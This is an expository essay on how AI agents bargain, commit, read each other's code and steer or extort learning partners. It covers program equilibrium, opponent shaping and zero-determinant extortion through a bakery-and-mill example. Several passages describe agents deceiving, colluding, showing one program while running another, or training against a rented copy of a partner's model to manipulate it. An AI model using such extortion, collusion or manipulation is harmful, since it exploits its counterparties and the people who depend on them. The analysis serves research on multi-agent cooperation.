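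Unlike most of the theorems about learning agents, this model doesn't assume that the two sides reach equilibrium, so they can misjudge each other and end up in a conflict that neither wanted. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that there are only two agents. It therefore leaves out reputation, and it doesn't estimate how often bargaining would fail.

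Incompatible commitments don't have to destroy everything. A reader commenting on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposes penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement. If each side demands 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both finish with 47 per cent, 3 points less than in an even split. If each demanded 60 per cent, the same rule would leave them with only 20 per cent each.

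Commitments also make threats more effective. The mill might program its agent to stop all deliveries for a month if the bakery disputes an invoice. Stopping deliveries would hurt the mill too, but the mill won't have to do it if the bakery believes the threat and pays. A promise can be easier to make if it has a visible exception, but Schelling notes that an exception weakens a threat, because the victim expects the threatener to use it to back out.

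Being able to make credible promises can even attract threats. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. Voters who can't prove how they voted can't sell their votes, but nobody can force them to vote a particular way either. Similarly, a bakery whose agent can irrevocably promise to hand over money might be a better target for extortion. Its owner could limit this risk by authorizing the agent to discuss only flour orders.

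### Holding a changing agent to its word

Schelling imagines a human buyer whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. The seller can rely on that limit because nobody is available to change it. But an AI agent's operator may be able to rewrite the agent's instructions in seconds without the seller noticing. The agent's notes and the model that reads them can also change.

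*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* defines the ability to commit as the ability to make others' picture of an agent's future behaviour match the agent's own. Current models would struggle to do this, since the ones Blandfort and Pawar tested were poor at predicting their own behaviour. Even an honest model might tell the mill it will do one thing and then do another.

The article considers several ways for AI systems to make commitments credible. They could inspect each other's workings, as some programs read each other's code, but learned systems are hard to interpret, and an agent could change something in its surroundings before the inspection began. A much more powerful system could arbitrate, though running it might cost more than the agreements were worth. Agents that already trust each other could vouch for one another, but someone in the chain has to know the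 agent being vouched for well.

The remaining option, a simple automatic mechanism outside the agent, seems the most promising for an agent that keeps changing. The bakery could put 8 in an account that pays the mill automatically if a payment is late. The mill would then still end up with 2 even if the agent rewrote its notes or switched to a new model. The mill would need to check only that the bakery couldn't empty the account and that whoever ran it wouldn't agree to release the money. The possibility of such a release is the weakness in the house buyer's bet, and Schelling suggests that overcoming it would take institutions with a reputation for never renegotiating.

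A legal contract with the bakery's owner would also survive a change of model, while a promise that depends on the model's own honesty might not. Anthropic may give as little as 60 days' notice before it shuts down a model, and the mill would then have to start learning about the successor. Wyse and colleagues argue that agents that people can start and stop at will may never build the stable reputation that sustains cooperation over time. The mill therefore has more reason to care about the bakery's reputation than about the agent's.

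Where outside enforcement is too expensive, the two sides can divide a deal into smaller steps. If the mill sends one load a day for six days and waits for payment after each, it risks about one load's payment at a time instead of six. Schelling recommends this because each side can test the other with little at stake, and the value of future deals gives both a reason to keep going. The Diplomacy agents that cheated late in the game showed that this works less well near the end of a relationship.

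All these arrangements need something an outsider can observe. An automatic account can check whether the bakery paid on Friday, but not whether the agent made a reasonable effort to find the money or shared a warning about next month's orders as soon as it could. Schelling advises writing the agreement around something visible instead, as firms do when they pay salespeople for sales because they can't measure effort. An adaptive agent may then learn to satisfy the measure without doing what its partner wanted, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

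## Programs that can read each other

If the mill could read the program behind the bakery's agent, it could work out how the agent would respond to a late lorry or a short delivery before either happened. This is the strongest reply to the argument that adaptability reduces cooperation. That argument relies on the assumption that partners can't predict an agent whose behaviour depends on its history, but they may be able to if they can see the rule by which its history determines its behaviour.

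### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. Suppose the bakery and the mill each submit a program to play a single round of their prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

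If both sides submit this program, each earns 3. If the bakery submits anything else, the mill's program defects and the bakery earns at most 1. Cooperation is stable even though they meet only once, because neither side can gain by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

The same method can also sustain unfair deals. Tennenholtz proves that it can support any outcome the game allows, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their best to punish it. In the bakery's game, that minimum is 1. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, describes one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the bakery's payoffs, the first would earn 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first accepts this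 because submitting any other program would leave it with at most 1.

Copy-matching is very fragile, though. Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break it, as would writing the same rule the other way round ("if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate"). Two companies that write their agents separately would almost never produce the same text. Looser matching has its own problems. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs checked each other's code for particular words, and thinks the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

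### Proving that the partner will cooperate

Checking what the partner's program does is more robust than checking how its text looks. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its partner will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. An extra space in the partner's code doesn't matter, and the partner's program can even be in a different programming language.

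When two of these programs meet, each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. They find these proofs and cooperate, provided they search far enough. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics to predict the outcome. After five minutes of discussion, around 95 per cent guessed that the searches would fail and the programs would defect.

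The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate. Each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the claim true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this without knowing whether such a proof exists. Löb's theorem says that if you can prove that a claim is true if it has a proof, then the claim does have a proof. So both programs find one and cooperate.

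Two programs will both defect if each follows the seemingly friendlier rule of cooperating unless it can prove that the other will defect. The same reasoning applies, this time to the claim that both defect. If they searched only for proofs of up to ten characters, neither would find one and both would cooperate. Inspecting each other more thoroughly therefore destroys their cooperation. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to institutions that get along mainly because they don't understand each other well.

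This complicates the reply, because the program was only a few lines long and the people who guessed wrong knew its full rule. Making a rule visible helps only observers who can reason about it correctly.

The program that cooperates only on proof never cooperates with a partner that defects. But it also defects against a partner that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled to analyse. This is a serious problem for language models, and Oesterheld himself asks which real programs anyone can prove things about. The search for a proof can also be very slow, because the time needed to check every possible string grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that programs could try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, but this works best when the two programs are similar.

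### Simulating the partner

A program could avoid proofs by running its partner's code and copying the result. But if both programs do this, each run starts another one and neither ever reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this by having the program cooperate without simulating its partner with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its partner's response to it and copies that response. The chain of simulations therefore stops eventually, and two of these programs always cooperate with each other. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

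With the bakery's payoffs, a partner that always defects earns 5 when the program cooperates outright and 1 when it copies:

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

A partner that always defects earns less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating, as long as ε is below one half. A partner that defects only some of the time can earn slightly more than 3. For example, if ε is 0.4, a partner that cooperates at random 80 per cent of the time earns 3.016. If ε is one third or less, no partner can gain by defecting, even occasionally.

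A lower ε gives defectors less but makes the chain longer. Each program needs (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations on average, or roughly 1/ε when ε is small. The last column of the table shows what happens if each act of copying has a 2 per cent chance of reversing the answer. Copying might be slightly unreliable with language models, which can give different answers to the same input.

| ε | Average payoff of a constant defector | Average nested simulations | Cooperation between two such programs, with copying errors |
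|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 99 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 19 | 78% |
| 0.10 | 1.40 | 9 | 87% |
| 0.20 | 1.80 | 4 | 93% |

A very small ε is a poor choice for unreliable agents because errors build up along the chain. It would also take a lot of computation if every simulation meant running a language model on pages of notes. Four runs might be reasonable for a flour order, but 99 probably wouldn't be. Oesterheld suggests that software could recognise the loop and skip to its result, but the code would have to be simple enough to analyse.

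Proof-based programs handle randomness better. Critch and colleagues describe a version that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its partner cooperates with at least that probability. When two of these programs meet, both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is 90 per cent when *q* is 0.95. Errors don't build up along a chain, but each program still has to prove a claim about its partner's probabilities.

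The bakery and the mill would not have to choose the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other, while the copy-matching program cooperates with neither. Cooperation can still fail if the two programs' settings are incompatible. One cautious proof-based program also checks that its partner would probably defect against a program that always defects. If it requires a probability of 95 per cent, it will reject a simulation-based program with an ε of 0.1, which would defect against such a program only 90 per cent of the time.

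Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) prove in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation also can't support every deal that copy-matching can unless the programs share a source of randomness, such as the haulage calendar in the delivery-day example.

### When the code depends on private information

The mill could read all of the bakery's code and still not know about the note that led to a larger order. The bakery could share its agent's notes, but they might also reveal the highest price the agent would pay.

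*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies this problem using the example of two countries on the verge of war. One country offers to divide a disputed territory but doesn't know how strong the other's army is. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover where its defences are weak. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out and receive an offer too low to accept. The two then go to war, even though there was a division both would have preferred.

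DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. The second country submits a program that admits the inspectors only if the first country's program will stick to an agreed division and not exploit what it learns. A country that submits a different program gets no information and faces a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it would expect under punishment, including outcomes that waste nothing. The bakery could likewise show its notes only to a mill program that would use them to plan deliveries but not to set prices.

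Each side's disclosure depends on the other's, which again creates a risk of a loop. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid it by extending Oesterheld's simulation method. They describe their result as an upper bound on cooperation and say current systems lack the abilities it requires.

The theorem also assumes that nobody can disclose false information. That is harder to guarantee for an agent's notes, since the agent writes them. A log of edits could show the mill when the agent wrote that a lorry was late, but the mill would need its own delivery records to check whether the lorry was late.

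An agent may not need full access to its partner's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to programs that receive only a belief about their partner's code, which may fit several different programs. It also considers a case where cooperation is bad for everyone else, in which two agents have broken a rule and each would gain by reporting the other. Staying silent is then the cooperative choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so agents that can read each other's code may find it easier to collude. Outsiders might therefore prefer the agents to be less sure of each other, as the bakery's customers might with its agent and the mill's.

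### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

For a long time, real programs made little use of each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind could read their opponents' code. The top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Language models have made reading unfamiliar code much more practical, though they estimate what a program will do instead of proving it.

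Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising names. Mistral Small was right only 40.2 per cent of the time when it answered immediately, but 79.7 per cent when it reasoned first. Models were less accurate on strategies that used random numbers.

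These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. But even a model that scored 100 per cent might be unable to predict whether the mill would punish a late payment, because the test would give tit-for-tat the same label as a program that always cooperates.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that agents can't usefully read each other's neural networks, because millions of numbers reveal little about behaviour. They instead represent each agent's policy as source code. A language model reads the partner's code, writes a program to respond to it, and improves that program using its scores and the results of software tests. The method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food on a grid. These are favourable cases, because partners who want to coordinate have no reason to write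 misleading code.

Glass uses plain-language descriptions of strategies instead of code. In his game, one player reads a description of the other player's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum equally or take all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, applied nine strategies to each other. The highest-scoring strategy was to share only with players who would share in return, and eight of the nine strategies shared with it. Five shared with the strategy that always shares, and only one shared with the strategy that always takes. These two strategies finished in the last two places.

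Describing strategies in plain language avoids the problem of the extra space, since a model can recognise the same rule in different words. But the model can also misread a cooperative strategy, and in Glass's game a player loses about five times as much by missing out on a share as by giving one. Some descriptions also allow more than one outcome. If two players will each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent with what they wrote. Claude chose sharing, but another reader might choose taking.

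In this tournament, the same model read the descriptions and carried them out, so no player could describe one strategy and follow another. But a company that publishes its agent's instructions can't guarantee that the agent will follow them faithfully.

### Reading an agent that is still learning

The programs in these theorems don't change after their partners have read them, but a learning agent might. Its behaviour over time depends on two rules:

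*a*ₜ = *f*(θₜ, *h*ₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = *U*(θₜ, *x*ₜ)

The first gives the agent's action *a*, which depends on its weights θ and on *h*, the history and instructions in its input. The second, its learning rule *U*, turns the current weights and new data *x* into the next weights. If the mill has today's weights, it can find out how the agent would respond today to any input. To know how the agent would respond in ten weeks, the mill also needs the learning rule and all the data that will arrive by then, including data from the bakery's other suppliers.

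Knowing the learning rule can still help for a while, even without the data. Suppose the bakery's agent has a trust score of 0.9 and cooperates with all its suppliers as long as the score is at least 0.5. The score falls by a tenth of its value whenever a supplier cheats, and never falls after an honest deal. The agent makes two deals a week with suppliers other than the mill. A mill that knows the score, the threshold and the learning rule can work out that six bad deals would bring the score down to 0.48. As long as the mill is honest itself, it can be sure of cooperation for two weeks, but not for three. Without the learning rule, it might expect the agent to cooperate indefinitely.

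If the score fell by only a hundredth each time, the guarantee would last 29 weeks. The faster an agent learns, the sooner its partner has to inspect it again. A guarantee like this would be much harder to work out for a language model, whose behaviour doesn't depend on a single score. Published weights for a frequently updated agent like Composer could be out of date within hours.

Inspection works better for agents that learn only from context, because only *h* changes. A partner with both the weights and the notes could run the agent and see what it does, but the weights alone wouldn't be enough. Two companies' agents could run identical code and pass Tennenholtz's test, yet behave in opposite ways because their notes differ.

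Code can quickly become outdated when both sides adapt. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in ten successive matches. Before each match, a model could read its opponent's program from the previous match and rewrite its own. After the first match, only 9.9 per cent of the new programs showed no sign of reacting to the opponent's last one. So the program a model had just read was usually about to change, partly in response to that model's own program.

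The programs also received their opponent's current code when they ran, but their use of it dropped sharply after the first match. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, simple variants of tit-for-tat worked well, and these need only the record of moves. This suggests that partners who meet often may not need to read each other's code. Reading code is most useful before partners have a shared history, or when a single defection could do a lot of damage.

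Visible code didn't reliably favour honest agents either. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive models didn't earn much more than their opponents. But when the researchers simulated successful types spreading, a population of deceptive agents was as stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as one of cooperative agents. In a coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers took over completely.

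### Is the visible code the code that runs?

A partner that can read an agent's weights may still not see most of what its owner chose. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats agent design as a game in its own right, in which each company picks a model, a prompt, tools and a fine-tuning method with its competitors' choices in mind. The bakery could publish its agent's weights but keep secret an instruction to pay late in December. Such an instruction could change the agent's behavior a great deal, since a small change to the prompt made GPT-4 forgiving.

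Companies also have good reasons not to reveal everything. Oesterheld points out that trading firms already use programs to deal with each other but keep the code secret, because competitors could exploit it.

Tennenholtz avoids the question of whether the visible code is genuine by having a shared computer run both programs and give each the other's text. The bakery and the mill use their own servers, so either could show one program and run another. They could move their agents to a host they both trust. Alternatively, a secure chip in each company's server could sign a statement identifying the software the server has loaded. The statement would have to cover the prompt, the tools and the notes as well as the model, and the agent would need a new statement whenever it edited its notes.

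Most businesses can't show a partner their agent's weights, because they rent a closed model. But the mill could rent the same model and run it with the bakery's prompt and notes, if the bakery agreed to share them. The mill would then have a working copy of the bakery's agent, at least until the agent wrote its next note or the vendor retired the model.

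## Learners that partners can steer

With a working copy of the bakery's agent, the mill could forecast next week's order and also test different ways of treating the agent. It could then choose whichever one led the agent to behave as the mill wanted. An agent that reliably adjusts to its partner may change its actions all the time, but its rule for changing them is predictable, so a partner who knows the rule can plan several moves ahead. This can help or harm the agent, depending on what the partner wants.

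### Leading a teammate to a better outcome

Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, study two agents that share every payoff but can't talk to each other. The follower always plays the best response to the leader's last move. It might be an old trading program that a firm depends on and can't easily modify, while the leader is a newer agent built to work alongside it. In one example each has three actions, and the table shows what the team earns:

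| | Follower: 0 | Follower: 1 | Follower: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader: 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader: 2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Suppose the leader and the follower have both settled on action 0, which earns the team 25 a round. They could earn 40 if both played action 2, but the follower won't move until the leader does. If the leader jumps straight to action 2, the team earns 25, 0, and then 40 in every later round. If the leader goes through action 1, the team earns 25, 10, 33, and then 40. Compared with earning 40 from the start, the team earns 55 less with the jump and 52 less with the gradual route. Either way, by the fourth round the team has earned more in total than if it had stayed at action 0.

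A follower that never adapted would have kept the team at 25. An unpredictable follower also limits what the leader can achieve. In a larger example, the leader aims for an outcome worth 100 when the follower responds reliably. When the follower acts at random 40 per cent of the time, the leader does better aiming for an outcome worth 99, because random actions do less harm there.

Longer memory makes the follower steadier, but the leader loses more payoff in steering it. If the follower responds to the leader's last three moves, the leader has to repeat a move before the follower changes its own. The jump then loses 95 in payoff and doesn't come out ahead until the seventh round. The gradual route loses 96 (Stone and colleagues print 106, but their payoffs give 96). Planning also gets harder. In under 30 seconds, their program could solve games with 60 actions each when the follower remembered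 one move, but only 4 actions each when it remembered five.

This is the best case for being steerable, since the leader knows the follower's rule for certain and both want the same thing.

### How extortion works

When interests conflict, a partner can use the same knowledge to take most of the gain. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) describe a family of strategies that do this, which they call extortionate. Against these strategies, the other player does best by cooperating, but the extorter gets the larger share of what cooperation adds.

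Their payoffs are the same as in the bakery's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection earns each side 1. Suppose the mill wants its own gain above 1 to be three times the bakery's. It can base each week's move on what happened the week before:

| Last week | Chance the mill cooperates next | Mill's gain over 1 | Bakery's gain over 1 | Mill's gain minus 3 × bakery's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
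| Only the mill cooperated | 13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only the bakery cooperated | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a week in which both cooperated, the mill goes from having cooperated for certain to a 22 in 26 chance of doing so again, a change of −4/26. After a week in which only the bakery cooperated, the mill's chance rises from 0 to 7/26. In every row, the change is the last column divided by 26. Over a long relationship these rises and falls have to cancel out, because the mill can't go on becoming more cooperative, or less, forever. The last column must therefore average zero, which means that:

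*s*ₘ − 1 = 3(*s*_b − 1)

Here *s*ₘ and *s*_b are the average weekly payoffs of the mill and the bakery. The equation holds whatever the bakery does and however much it remembers. All the bakery can choose is how much there is to divide:

| Bakery cooperates | Mill's average | Bakery's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

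An agent that adjusts its behaviour to earn more will therefore gradually move towards cooperating every week, while the mill ships inferior flour in 4 weeks out of 11. Press and Dyson simulated a player that improved its own score in small steps against an extorter with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the player ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59, while the extorter earned 3.94.

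A bakery that understood the mill's strategy could refuse and defect every week. The bakery would lose 0.91 a week and the mill 2.73, giving the mill good reason to offer better terms. But refusing only works if the mill notices. If the mill has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, the bakery loses money for nothing. The extorter's advantage, like the rigid hawk's, comes from keeping its strategy fixed while its partner responds.

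Extortionate strategies do badly against each other. If two players each insist on three times the other's gain, neither can gain anything, so each earns 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that such strategies are unstable in an evolving population for similar reasons. An extorter could do better by recognising other extorters and treating them differently, but the paper predicts that other strategies would evolve ways around this.

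### What a learner with no regrets can miss

Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee that sounds like protection against being exploited. A learner's regret is the difference between what its best single action would have earned over the whole game and what it did earn:

regret = max over *i* of Σ *r*(*i*, *t*) − Σ *r*(*i*ₜ, *t*)

Here *r*(*i*, *t*) is what action *i* would have earned in round *t*, and *i*ₜ is the action the learner chose. A "no-regret" learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

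Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, the partner of such a learner can always get very close to its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other side respond. In the invoice dispute, the mill can do this by insisting every time. The bakery's learner soon almost always gives way, and the mill averages nearly 4.

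In some games the partner can do much better than that. Here is one of their examples with slightly simplified payoffs, the mill's first:

| | Bakery: Left | Bakery: Middle | Bakery: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Mill: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the mill had to commit, it could earn no more than 0. It would like to play Bottom while the bakery plays Right, but if the mill played Bottom more than half the time, the bakery would switch to Middle.

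Now suppose the bakery's learner plays whichever action would have earned the most in total so far, as several standard no-regret algorithms roughly do. The mill plays Top for 50 rounds, then Bottom for 50. The learner plays Left for the first half. After the switch, Left loses its small lead within about five rounds, and the learner moves to Right because Middle's total is still far below zero from the first half. The mill then earns 2 a round for the remaining 45 rounds, or 90 in total.

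The learner finishes with 0 and no regret, since no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. But playing Middle in the 45 rounds when it played Right would have earned it 45 more. A stricter measure called swap regret counts this mistake, because it compares each action the learner used with the alternatives in those same rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with no swap regret prevents its partner from earning more than the Stackelberg value. The same is true of any no-regret learner that has only two actions or plays a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

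All three of the bakery's games have two actions, so the mill couldn't use this trick there. In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner is also safe from extortion, but only because it would end up defecting nearly always, even against a mill that would have rewarded cooperation. It would do so because regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed. To be open to cooperation in this game, a learner has to notice that its own moves affect its partner's later ones, but responding to that effect also lets an extorter exploit it.

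Knowing a learner's rule doesn't always make steering it practical. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) asked whether there is an efficient way to find the best plan against learners that follow past totals. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend an earlier result for one popular algorithm and prove that no efficient method exists in general, even for finding a nearly best plan, unless P = NP. This result concerns the hardest games, which have many actions, and a small game like the one above is easy to plan for. Steering several learners at once can also go wrong, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which someone facing two learners earns less than the Stackelberg value.

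### Agents trained to shape other learners

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning took up steering mainly to get cooperation, because ordinary learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tend to end up defecting. The best-known early method is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its own settings θ₁ to raise its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the partner's settings θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent allows for the step its partner is about to take:

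V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

The added term is the step an ordinary learner would take in θ₂ to raise its own reward V₂, with α as the step size. The step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose θ₁ partly for its effect on what the partner learns. Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat this way. But *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) points out that a LOLA agent has to know its partner's learning rule and looks only one step ahead.

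A 2022 method called M-FOS removed both restrictions by treating the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. Its agents learned which ways of treating the partner led to higher rewards after many updates, without a model of how the partner learns. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they rediscovered extortion on their own.

Garcia Segura and colleagues carried this over to language models, using two copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B. One copy updated its weights after every 20 rounds of play. The other, the shaper, updated only after its partner had done so five times, so its training rewarded moves that changed the partner in ways useful to the shaper. Without a shaper, both copies learned to defect and each earned 1 a round. With one, the shaper earned 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10, much less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The shaper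 cooperated a lot at first, then less, and finally hardly at all. Just showing one copy a longer record of play didn't have this effect.

In a stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Two ordinary learners hunted the hare in 90 per cent of runs and averaged 1.30 each, but when one was paired with a shaper, both hunted the stag and earned 3.96. These settings were very simple, since each move was a single word and the models couldn't negotiate.

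A newer method called DUOS needs to see only both sides' moves and the agent's own payoffs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained one neural network to decide how another should change after each match. In a prisoner's dilemma with the bakery's payoffs, after 50 matches against DUOS, an ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. At those rates the learner earned about 0.6 a round.

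When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. DUOS got its results by changing strategy at the right times, so a partner who inspected only its final strategy would have missed how it worked. Press and Dyson's extorter, by contrast, can keep the same strategy forever.

### How mutual extortion turned into cooperation

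Adaptability seems to be a weakness when interests conflict, but Weis and colleagues found that it can also produce cooperation if both sides can be extorted and both keep learning.

The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each side got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one side defected, it got 2 and the other got −1. Each agent used a small neural network that took the whole game so far as input. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, and it was not told which kind of partner it had. The fixed strategy was defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

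The researchers trained agents either with standard reinforcement learning or with a method they call Predictive Policy Improvement. The second method trains a network to predict how games continue, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choice towards the action that seems to earn more. Later training teaches the network to predict this improved behaviour. Agents trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other, though each was trying to maximise only its own reward.

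To find out why, Weis and colleagues built the result up in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out what kind of partner it had and switch to the best response within a single game, with no change to its weights.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing in a way that made cooperation the frozen agent's best response while defecting often enough to take the larger share.
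3. They let two of these extorters play each other and keep learning. Within each game, each pushed the other towards cooperating more. Training then reinforced the change, and they moved towards full cooperation.

In Press and Dyson's algebra, extorters never change, and two of them earn no more than if they had both defected. The last stage ended differently because its extorters also adapted. Each was in the same position as the bakery in the table above, where cooperating more earns more. Because both responded to that incentive, neither could keep an unfair share. The mixed training combines all three stages, because the fixed strategies keep every agent adaptive and the other learners keep trying to take advantage of it.

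The explanation fits the data well for agents trained by prediction, but less well for those trained by standard reinforcement learning. With standard reinforcement learning, pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first but sometimes fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random start. Extorters trained this way earned about 1.25 a round from their frozen victims. Those trained by prediction earned about 0.9, less than the 1 they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

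### Why identifying the partner led to defection

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the setup to see which ones mattered. In one version, agents trained only against another learner and never met the fixed strategies. They ended in mutual defection. An agent that only ever meets one kind of partner has no reason to learn to tell partners apart, so it doesn't become adaptive within a game, and the other side has nothing to steer. (For the prediction method, the researchers also changed the games that the network learned from beforehand, so the missing partners may not be the only cause.)

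In another version, agents trained with the full mix but were told at the start of each game whether their partner was a fixed strategy or another learner. If it was a fixed strategy, they also received its exact probabilities. These agents, too, ended in mutual defection.

So more information about the partner removed cooperation, probably because the signal splits the training in two. When the partner plays a fixed strategy, the agent can look up the strategy's probabilities and doesn't have to infer anything from the partner's moves. When the partner is a learner, the agent can use a separate policy, which develops just as it would if the fixed strategies didn't exist. Without the signal, the agent has to treat every new partner as one that might be worth adapting to.

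This result doesn't contradict the theorems in which programs cooperate by reading each other's code, because those programs see how the partner would respond to them. The agents in this experiment saw the full rule of partners that couldn't learn but only a label for partners that could, and cooperation failed with the labelled partners. The result is therefore a warning about labels during training, and it doesn't show what would happen if a trained agent later found out who its partner was.

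*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) found a similar effect in a different setup, where agents could choose their partners. Mutual cooperation spread only when agents didn't know who their opponents were. The paper's explanation is different. When agents can identify their opponents, a cooperative agent has to learn how to treat many individuals to avoid exploitation, while a defector can profit by learning to exploit just one. The result supports the general point that identifying partners can hurt cooperation between learners, but it doesn't test the mechanism Weis and colleagues propose.

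### The training mix matters

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of training partners can determine whether an agent that shapes others will cooperate with a copy of itself. They had each method play against a copy of itself and scored its payoff on a scale where 0 is the worst entrant in their tournament and 1 is the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS agents trained against ordinary learners scored 0.005. Agents that used the same method but also trained against other shapers scored 1.03, slightly above the best entrant.

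DUOS also cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4 per cent of rounds, even though it took advantage of ordinary learners and wasn't told which it was facing. This is weaker support for Weis and colleagues than it seems, because when DUOS met a copy during training, each received the average of their two rewards. It therefore didn't have to discover cooperation with copies out of self-interest.

Shapers trained only to exploit can also seriously harm each other. In Lee and colleagues' version of chicken, a game like the invoice dispute, M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, learned to drive straight on. DUOS didn't give way to them either, so they mostly crashed.

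Weis and colleagues argue that their result should carry over to large language models, which already adapt in context and learn from very varied data. This is plausible, but they tested only one game, with two players and small networks. Half the training games were against strategies drawn evenly from all possible probabilities, and real partners are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Adapting in context also isn't enough by itself, since Liu and colleagues found that cooperation between language models often fell as the models saw more of the past. The theory also requires training against partners that are themselves learning to take advantage, which is different from training on varied text.

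### When only one side keeps learning

Mutual extortion led to cooperation only because both agents could still change their weights. The agent with frozen weights kept adapting within each game but never learned to resist extortion. Most business agents today are similarly limited, because their developers rarely retrain the underlying models.

The mill could rent the model behind the bakery's agent, have its own agent practice against it in thousands of simulated negotiations, and then send that agent to the next real one. The mill's agent could learn how the model tends to react to a late delivery, an apology or a threat without seeing the bakery's notes. The bakery's agent would treat every exchange as new and adjust sensibly to it.

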